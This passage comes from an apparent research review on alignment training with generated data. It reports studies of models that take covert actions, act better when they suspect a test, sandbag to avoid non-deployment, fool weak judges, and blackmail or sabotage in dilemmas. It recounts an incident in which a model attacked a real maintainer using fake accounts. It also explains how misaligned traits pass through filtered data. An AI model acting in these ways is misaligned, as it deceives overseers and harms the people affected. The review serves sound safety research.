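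For the same stage of OLMo's training, Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points, from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used different questions and up to four increasingly forceful objections, so the model already gave way most of the time before preference training. Both teams found an increase, though they disagree about its size, and the training that produced it required no human labels.

The instructions to an AI judge can have a similar effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when it was trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked 20 values that were likely to cause this. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

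### Training a model to hold its ground

Wei and colleagues showed that a model can reject a false statement when asked about it directly, yet agree with it when the prompt includes someone who believes it. They gave Flan-PaLM models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest rejected the sums nearly every time, but when the prompt introduced a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

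To correct this, the researchers turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They then used a template to add an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, whether or not it was true. For each model, they removed the claims it misjudged when the professor's opinion was left out. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, it can't learn that the truth doesn't depend on the professor's opinion, and may learn to agree or disagree at random.

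After this training, the models repeated users' opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy 4.7–10.0% less often. All but the smallest also almost always rejected the false sums, even though the new data contained no mathematics. The smallest model, which may have been guessing all along, always agreed with the false sums after the training.

This data was generated from a template, and the correct answers came from existing labels. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses the model's own answers instead. Its method records the model's answer to a plain question, then trains the model to give the same answer when the user says they prefer a wrong one. This needs no answer key, because the model only has to learn to ignore the user's preference. But if its first answer was wrong, the model learns to keep giving that wrong answer.

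Another risk is teaching a model to contradict everyone. To guard against this, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) balances users who are wrong with users who are right in 1,000 preference pairs built from trivia questions with known answers.

Personal advice can't be checked against a list of correct answers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking advice, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was more likely to give in when users pushed back, so Anthropic built artificial relationship scenarios based on the ways users had pushed back. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Claude's constitution.

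To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when discussing relationships, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new data caused this, since much else had changed between the models. AI graders did most of the marking, and people checked only a small sample. Still, a grader can assess part of this behaviour from the conversation alone, such as whether an answer declares a user's partner guilty based only on the user's account, even though it can't determine whether the partner is in the wrong.

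### Covert actions and the suspicion of a test

A model's honesty about its own conduct is harder to test, because a model that hides its misconduct well looks the same as one that behaves well. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. The researchers looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short written policy before acting, a method called deliberative alignment. The policy's first rule prohibits covert actions and strategic deception.

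The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The tests covered more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training environments. These drops are good evidence that the training carried over to new situations.

The improvement was smaller on conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, where a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a program that it hadn't. Deception in these conversations fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it says it doesn't fully understand why the reduction wasn't larger.

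One possible reason is that the trained models recognised tests more often. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. Suppose a model acts covertly 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 90%, the measured rate of covert action falls from 8% to 1%, even though the model is no more honest when it thinks the situation is real.

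OpenAI's results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models' awareness of being tested. Reinforcement learning for capabilities also increased this awareness, so the problem is likely to grow even if developers stop training against covert actions. Test awareness also weakens human evaluation, since a person can correctly judge a model's conduct in a test and still learn little about how it behaves elsewhere.

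### Rewarding confessions

In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report its own misconduct after completing a task. Once the model has answered, OpenAI prompts it to list the instructions it should have followed, assess whether it followed them, and describe any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

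In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, regardless of their actual length, to make them look right. In its confession, it acknowledged that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words.

The reward model doesn't need a label in advance showing whether the answer complied. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why honest confessions should still earn more reward. If an honest attempt at a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick earns more on average. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But a model that admits the trick can point to the exact line of code, which makes the admission easy to verify. Honesty therefore earns more in the confession as long as the judge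 accepts such admissions more than half the time.

OpenAI tested this by having a weak judge, which was poor at counting words, grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end of training, it admitted nearly all its failures.

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaves as well as how often it confesses. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of the time it did so, compared with about 7% if it broke them in 60% of cases. OpenAI says most missed confessions came from genuine confusion. Confessions also can't prevent misconduct, and Barak and colleagues warn that they may leave out problems nobody thought to ask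 about.

In later tests, training made confessions more complete on most evaluations but apparently less complete on one for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. In that evaluation, the model was told in its prompt that OpenAI wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit. A judge can check an answer for mistakes, but the answer doesn't show why the model made them.

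Generated data can teach a model to get facts right, state suitable confidence and withstand pressure from users, at least on questions where a reliable source or answer key exists. It can probably also teach a model to admit that it broke instructions, if a judge can verify the breach once the model points it out. Developers have no comparable check on a model's reasons for acting, or on how it behaves when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

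## Can generated documents and advice teach values that carry over to new situations?

Developers can train and test a model in only a small share of the situations it will meet. Its behaviour in the rest depends on how it generalises, and a model can generalise from the same training data in several ways. Suppose every example shows an assistant declining to threaten people in ordinary chats. A model could learn that threats are wrong, or only that chat assistants don't make them. Both lessons fit the data, and they lead to different behaviour only in new situations, such as when the model controls a company's email account and has a reason to misuse it.

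More examples of the same kind can't determine which lesson the model learns. Developers have therefore tried generating conversations that give reasons for good conduct, as well as articles and stories about AI systems that behave well. Both have worked well in Anthropic's tests. In tests elsewhere, the results for documents are mixed, and they seem worst when something in later training conflicts with what the documents teach.

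### Why a story might matter

When a pretrained model continues a prompt about an AI that is about to be shut down, it can draw on plenty of science fiction in which machines turn on their makers. Chat training adds an assistant character that behaves better, but Kutasov and colleagues think the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where chat training has gaps. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

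Synthetic document training tries to change those underlying expectations. A language model writes articles, reports and fiction rather than chats between a user and an assistant, and the student learns to predict this text as it learned to predict web pages. Researchers also call the method alignment midtraining, because it normally comes between pretraining and chat training. Fiction is useful partly because a narrator can explain why a character decided against something, whereas a chat transcript often shows only the decision.

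Hundreds of millions of tokens are hard to generate without a lot of repetition. In Anthropic's pipeline, Claude lists about a hundred types of document, divides them into several thousand subtypes (one is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI) and writes several documents for each. Another copy of Claude rewrites every draft to fit the constitution, and a final scoring step removes poor ones. The instructions forbid invented facts about the world, because the student would learn those too, and ban overused names such as Chen and Sarah. They also require a range of tones, so some of the documents criticise the constitution.

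### Refusing, and explaining why

Kutasov and colleagues measured carry-over with three fictional dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of generated conversations.

| Extra training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
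| Good conduct in close variants of the test | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every conversation in the first set showed a model passing up an opportunity very similar to those in the test, but the improvement was small. To get better answers, the researchers gave the model an extra instruction when it responded, then deleted that instruction before training. The most effective instruction was for the model to think carefully about the role of AI, be open about its uncertainty and work within established rules.

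Two of the published examples show the difference. Without the instruction, an AI that manages ship repairs considers what a rival system means for its goals, then briefly declines to sabotage it. With the instruction, an AI in a similar position reasons that altering performance data would be falsifying records, and decides to tell its managers that they are using a bad measure. Both behave well, but the second explains its reasons in much more detail.

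The advice conversations are less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model has nothing at stake. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval, since attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and suggests letting software act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse. Training on about 3 million tokens of such conversations improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on the conversations also had the best overall score for misconduct in an automated audit, while training on the near-copies had not improved audit results.

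Claude wrote these conversations in six steps, and the researchers tested two of the steps by leaving them out. In the fourth step, Claude makes the user's message more realistic, for instance by removing background that a real user wouldn't give. Without this step, misconduct rose to 2%, which is within the margin of error. In the last step, Claude rewrites its answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, misconduct rose to 19%, barely better than not using the data at all, even though Claude had been told to follow the constitution when it wrote the first answer. This is a little surprising, because an extra instruction without any rewriting had been enough to reduce misconduct to 3% with the near-copies. Perhaps near-copies work with weaker explanations because they also show the student what to do in the test. Advice doesn't show this, so any benefit has to come from good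 reasoning.

Selecting examples worked poorly compared with improving them. Anthropic's RLHF reward model was bad at selecting them, probably because its training data was mostly chats without tools and contained few cases of an AI agent turning down a chance to do wrong. Scoring more examples does not solve this problem, because a reward model with that gap in its training will still miss the same fault in the examples it selects.

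### Teaching a character through documents

Kutasov and colleagues next tried to teach the constitution as a whole. They took a pretrained model and trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, then on a small set of ordinary chat data. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model trained without the documents. These models had far less chat training than Claude Sonnet 4, so the 65% isn't comparable with the 22% above. The constitution doesn't discuss the test scenarios directly, and the stories weren't about blackmail. The blackmail rate was still falling when the documents and stories totaled about 350 million tokens.

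When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, the student model remembered less of the constitution and made up more. They think this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while chat data mostly teaches them how the assistant talks. Training on an assistant that confidently states unfamiliar facts may teach the student to invent things. Documents that discussed the constitution, as a class essay might, also worked better than documents that prescribed behaviour.

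About 12,000 more stories showed characters with what the researchers call good mental health, who set boundaries and handled criticism calmly. Adding these stories cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the psychological theme was responsible, and say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have had the same effect.

A model could also learn to recite the constitution without being influenced by it. Among models trained on different amounts of text, those that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less. This is encouraging but only partial evidence that the constitution influenced them, because training on more documents could have improved memory and behavior separately.

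The benefit also lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them with constitution documents, and trained all four on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Those three kept their advantage throughout. However, this training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

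### Documents during pretraining

Anthropic used its documents to further train models that had already been trained on internet text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to see how much the internet's discussion of AI affects them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two versions, about 1% of the text was generated documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the systems behaving well in one version and badly in the other. For a third version, they removed most text about AI.

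Each of the 4,174 test questions offered a good action and a bad one that would be useful to an AI with aims of its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Roughly 2,800 generated documents covered each situation in the article questions, but none were written for the textbook questions. The table gives the share of bad choices before any chat training.

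| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did more than removing bad ones. One possible reason is that the added documents often describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, while a model trained on almost no text about AI has no examples of such decisions to learn from. After identical chat and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last 1% of the training before the chat stage. Adding the documents lowered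 average scores on general ability by two to four percentage points.

The textbook result shows that the effect extends beyond the particular situations in the documents, but not that it extends very far, since the test questions are still multiple-choice questions about what an AI should do, in the same format. The models were too weak for tests in which they would have to act.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested some of the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI. A third copy received neither set. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems.

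On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On most of the chat-based tests, the two copies trained on different kinds of extra documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy without extra documents. On tasks where the model had to act, such as impossible programming problems that test whether a model will cheat, the three averages were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made alignment questions more prominent to the model, in which case the good behaviour they described would have contributed little.

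Anthropic's best results came from a similar quantity of text, so quantity alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Anthropic's documents describe one particular character in detail, and Anthropic's later training included examples of that character. OpenAI used scenarios about many different AI systems and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. If documents work mainly by helping a model generalise from later safety training, OpenAI's experiment would have missed most of the benefit. The two studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

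### The same examples with a different reason

Model spec midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, relies on that interaction. The student first reads documents that explain the values behind a set of behaviours, and then trains on demonstrations of some of them. The explanation is meant to determine what the student learns from the demonstrations. In one experiment, the demonstrations favour cream cheese. One set of documents connects this preference with affordability and another with America. The experiment tests whether the student then favours affordable things or American things in general, depending on which set it read.

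*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of these experiments, including one on misconduct in dilemmas like Anthropic's. For the open model Qwen2.5-32B, Li's team had reported a misconduct rate of 68% at the start, 48% after fine-tuning on good answers with reasoning, and 5% when the model was trained on the documents before fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues tested the same published models and got 67%, 48% and 3%. For the newer Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone lowered the rate to 14%, and adding the documents lowered it only to 11%.

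The cream cheese result proved less reliable. Documents about America can make a model more pro-American without any help from the demonstrations, so Baines and colleagues calculated how much the combination adds:

interaction = (documents and demonstrations − demonstrations only) − (documents only − neither)

Suppose documents raise a model's pro-American score from 30 to 40 without demonstrations and from 35 to 60 with them. The interaction is then 25 − 10 = 15 points. In the actual results, across six models and both values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases and marginally positive in one, with no clear interaction in the other five. The model with the largest interaction for affordability had none for America.

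### A small amount of conflicting data

Baines and colleagues also built an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. A charter requires the clerk to choose a qualified crew by rules such as who has had the fewest runs this year. A clerk motivated by profit would choose the cheapest crew. A program works out the correct choice under either motive, so the test doesn't rely on an AI judge.

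The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. It was trained first on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. On test assignments where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a model trained on unrelated documents. The documents apparently led the model to treat the ambiguous assignments as examples of following the charter rather than of seeking profit.

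Then the researchers changed 2% of the examples, 164 in all, to cases in which the clerk chose profit over the charter. Adherence fell from 90% to 13%. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised adherence only to 17%. In the opposite experiment, the share of cases in which a model taught to seek profit chose the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%.

This makes sense because the 164 demonstrations were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives, and they all favored the same one. The other 98% of the examples fitted both equally well. The same number of demonstrations would have been just as powerful in support of the charter. For the model that had read unrelated documents, 164 demonstrations of following the charter at the expense of profit raised adherence from 37% to 77%, which was most of the effect of training on 190 million tokens of relevant documents.

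Demonstrations don't help with rules that nobody thought to demonstrate, though, and those are the rules developers most need documents to teach. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew. Baines and colleagues described all seven in the documents but used only five in the later demonstrations, which this time all favoured the charter. On assignments that depended on one of the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air made the charter's choice 53% of the time, against 19% without the documents. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

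In another experiment, models were trained on text about an imaginary programming language called Python 4, then fine-tuned on examples of half the rules being tested. The models' use of the other half declined during fine-tuning, from about 75% to 50% in the largest model. So training a model on part of a code of conduct may weaken its adherence to the rest.

Reinforcement learning also reduced the influence of the documents. When a model learned the ambiguous assignments from rewards without reasoning first, the charter documents made a difference of only about eight percentage points. Models that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word before choosing the cheaper crew.

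### How far this resembles laboratory practice

The invented world differs from a laboratory's training in several ways that probably make the documents look less effective than they are. Its charter is an arbitrary procedure, while a vast amount of human writing supports honesty and kindness. The demonstrations often name a crew in a single line without explanation, whereas Anthropic got its best results from answers that gave many reasons. Baines and colleagues tried adding a sentence that mentioned the charter to each answer and found no strong effect, but mentioning the charter gives little reason for the answer. They also used a short version of chat training and ran most experiments only once. They expect leading developers to have better, unpublished methods.

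The conflicting data is the more realistic part, because a laboratory trains its models on many kinds of tasks, and some will accidentally reward a shortcut or a small deception. Keeping such cases below 2% of the data relevant to a given value may be difficult, particularly since nobody knows in advance which they are.

A repeat of the model spec experiment gives a better idea of what might happen in practice, because it used dilemmas about misconduct and most of the demonstrations actively supported the desired values. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the demonstrations with answers that contradicted those values. With documents, Qwen2.5's misconduct rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the answers were bad, and to 67%, its starting rate, when 20% were bad. Without documents, it rose from 44% to 65% when 2% were bad. The documents therefore still halved misconduct at the 2% level, a much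 better result than in the invented world. But they didn't make the model's values robust, and a developer who tested the model only before the bad data arrived would have greatly underestimated its later misconduct.

### What models say and what they do

A developer who only talked to GLM-4.5-Air wouldn't have noticed the change in it either. The version that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time scored about the same on a quiz about the charter's rules. They listed the rules equally fully when asked how they would choose a crew, and they were about equally likely to say that a business should put its rules before profit.

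Kutasov and colleagues found a milder gap in Claude. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5 and in models whose chat training included answers consistent with the constitution.

A serious example of the gap between stated and enacted values emerged in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended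 scope in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its usual safeguards against hacking off. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the situation with simulated tools. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the attack.

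With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. When it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. The model therefore usually followed an explicit prohibition, but did not act on facts from which it could have inferred one.

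Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question, and the gap was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model, didn't attack, but it also showed more signs of suspecting an alignment test, so its better conduct may not carry over to real work.

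The gap may exist partly because a direct question makes a model consider something it would otherwise overlook. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also tended to reason its way towards the attack. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for Claude in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file.

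Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without knowing the details of the training. Anthropic has used versions of its advice and document methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 probably had such training too. The incident shows that these methods were not enough, but not that they failed, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved without them.

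Training in settings closer to the model's actual work may help. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat tasks about harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, yet its conduct in the three dilemmas improved faster during training. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) had broader success with a more direct approach, rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, they report improvements on dozens of tests, including in domains outside the training, and that these improvements persisted under adversarial pressure.

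## Can unwanted traits pass through data that looks clean?

Unwanted traits can pass through data that looks clean, at least when the teacher and the student began as the same model. In the experiments described so far, students learned from the content of generated data, such as refusals, corrections and stories. But a student can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, even lists of numbers. Researchers call this subliminal learning. It matters for alignment because developers usually screen generated data by its content, and here the content is harmless.

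### Owls in the numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction, and asked it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?" Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that this student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline did. Training on numbers alone can't explain the change, because the comparison included students trained on lists that the same model produced without the owl instruction.

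Misalignment also passed through filtered data. A teacher model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on math problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked fine. The student trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

### Why almost any output will do

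Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teacher and student models that start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If training has changed the teacher's weights slightly, and the student then takes one small enough step towards imitating the teacher's output on any input, that step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them.

A model with two weights is enough to show why. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input, and both weights start at 0. Learning to love owls changes the teacher's weights to 1 and 2. Given the unrelated input (3, 1), the teacher puts out 5 and the student 0, so the student's error is 5. The standard training rule changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a small learning rate. With a rate of 0.01, the student's weights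 change by 0.15 and 0.05. Multiplying these by the teacher's changes and adding up shows whether the two moved in the same direction:

0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25 = 0.01 × 5²

The sum always equals the learning rate times the squared error, so no input can make it negative.

The guarantee fails if the student's starting weights differ from the teacher's. With starting weights of 4 and 0, the student outputs 12, its error is −7, and its weights change by −0.21 and −0.07. The sum is now −0.35. Because it is negative, the student's weights are moving against the change that gave the teacher its preference for owls, even though the student's output is getting closer to the teacher's.

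The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed small networks through a whole training run. Each network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of steps, its training also pushed it very slightly towards classifying digits as the teacher did. When they removed those pushes, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

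The owl teacher doesn't quite fit the theorem, because an instruction changed its behaviour but not its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such an instruction works largely like a constant push on the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar push. When they cancelled the push while the teacher was writing its numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. This may also explain why some traits don't transfer. For four animals, the push alone couldn't produce the preference, and the students didn't acquire it.

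### When teacher and student differ

Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed its traits to students based on the same model, but not to students based on Qwen2.5. In the original study, the only two different models that passed traits to each other were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues think were trained from the same earlier version.

Later work has found this limit to be less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small open models that share only part of their history. Across a wide range of training settings, they counted the students that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

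| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between models that don't share a starting point, but the effect is usually small. The strongest transfer between different models tended to need such long training that the student models got worse at ordinary text.

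Traits can also pass between different models when the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train small models from large ones. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 such pairings. Much of this transfer isn't really hidden, though, because the probabilities include those for animal names. Leaving out the names reduced transfer sharply, and almost eliminated it in one direction between two models of different sizes.

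The limits on transfer between unrelated models are only partly reassuring, because laboratories often train a model on data written by that model or a closely related one. Anthropic did this with Claude's advice conversations.

### Paraphrases, verdicts and chess

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are more typical training data for a chat model than lists of numbers. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased 1,000 sentences about other subjects, and an AI judge discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Training a student model on the remaining paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points compared with training on a neutral model's paraphrases.

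When the teacher then paraphrased insults, such as the claim that dolphins are vicious bullies, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. For eagles, the increase was 11.1 points with unrelated sentences and 12.8 with hostile ones. According to a second AI judge and some manual checking, the teacher softened the hostility in fewer than 0.5% of cases, probably too few to explain the increases. The effect was only about two points for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls.

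A judge can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student wrote the number lists, and a copy of the same model, instructed to love cats, supplied only the preference labels. After DPO on those labels, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points above that of a control. When the labels were reversed, it was 7.9 points below. In some cases, a second round of labelling and training strengthened the effect. The labels came from the judge's internal probabilities, whereas most AI judges give written verdicts. Still, the result shows that a student can absorb more from a judge than the preference for a teacher's style that underlies preference leakage.

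Traits more complicated than a favourite animal transfer only in part. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a phrase and had it answer unrelated questions. Students trained on the answers counted correctly 44% of the time, up from 27%, and 60% in the most favourable set-up. Another teacher cheated in nearly every game against a chess program. Its students were trained only on numbers and the teacher's probabilities for them, yet tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues say these results show that such transfer is possible, but don't claim to know how much it matters in commercial training.

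### Is it a side effect of cheap fine-tuning?

Many of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which saves compute by freezing a model's original weights and training a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that LoRA itself produces the effect. They trained students on 10,000 number lists, using LoRA at many ranks and also full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Transfer peaked at an intermediate rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning.

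The effect was also sensitive to the student's instructions. A student trained under Qwen's standard instructions, which include the model's name and maker, preferred wolves in up to 50% of its answers when tested under the same instructions, but in about 13% when tested without them.

The argument about rank hasn't held up well. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traces the peak at middling ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank, when small add-ons need a higher one. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the most. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference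 strongly, which weakens the support that the smaller dataset seems to give Nief and colleagues. These figures are closer to a worst case than an average, since the researchers reported whichever learning rate gave the most transfer. But Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full fine-tuning, and the digit networks had no add-on.

LoRA therefore seems to strengthen the effect rather than create it. Feng and colleagues suspect that a student with little room to memorise thousands of separate lists learns a simpler change that fits them all, and that a liking for cats is one such change. More data would strengthen the effect in the same way, by making memorisation harder. If they are right, a developer who finds no transfer in a small trial has learned little about a full-scale run on the same teacher's output. Still, the effect is fragile, which probably makes it less dangerous in practice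 than one would expect from the headline numbers.

### Searching the data for the trait

Cloud and colleagues searched for the hidden traits with AI classifiers and by reading many examples themselves, but neither method found them reliably. Traits are sometimes easier to detect in related data. Earlier researchers had passed preferences between model families through a teacher's answers to everyday questions, and Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often spot traces of the preference in those answers.

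Another approach is to filter examples by their effect on the student rather than by their content. Data attribution estimates how much each training example pushed the student towards a particular behaviour, so in principle a developer could delete the most influential ones. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of this on three models. It worked well for a preference for dogs in one model. The top-ranked 30% of examples were enough to produce the full effect, and training on only the low-ranked ones left the student with a weaker preference for dogs than it had originally. The ranking was much less useful for elephants in the same model, and in another model it was nearly useless except for dogs. Masking individual pieces of text worked better than deleting whole examples. The best overall method masked the points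 where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers, but it requires having those other teachers.

These methods also need someone to name the trait first, which a developer worried about an unknown fault can't do. Even correctly guessing the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

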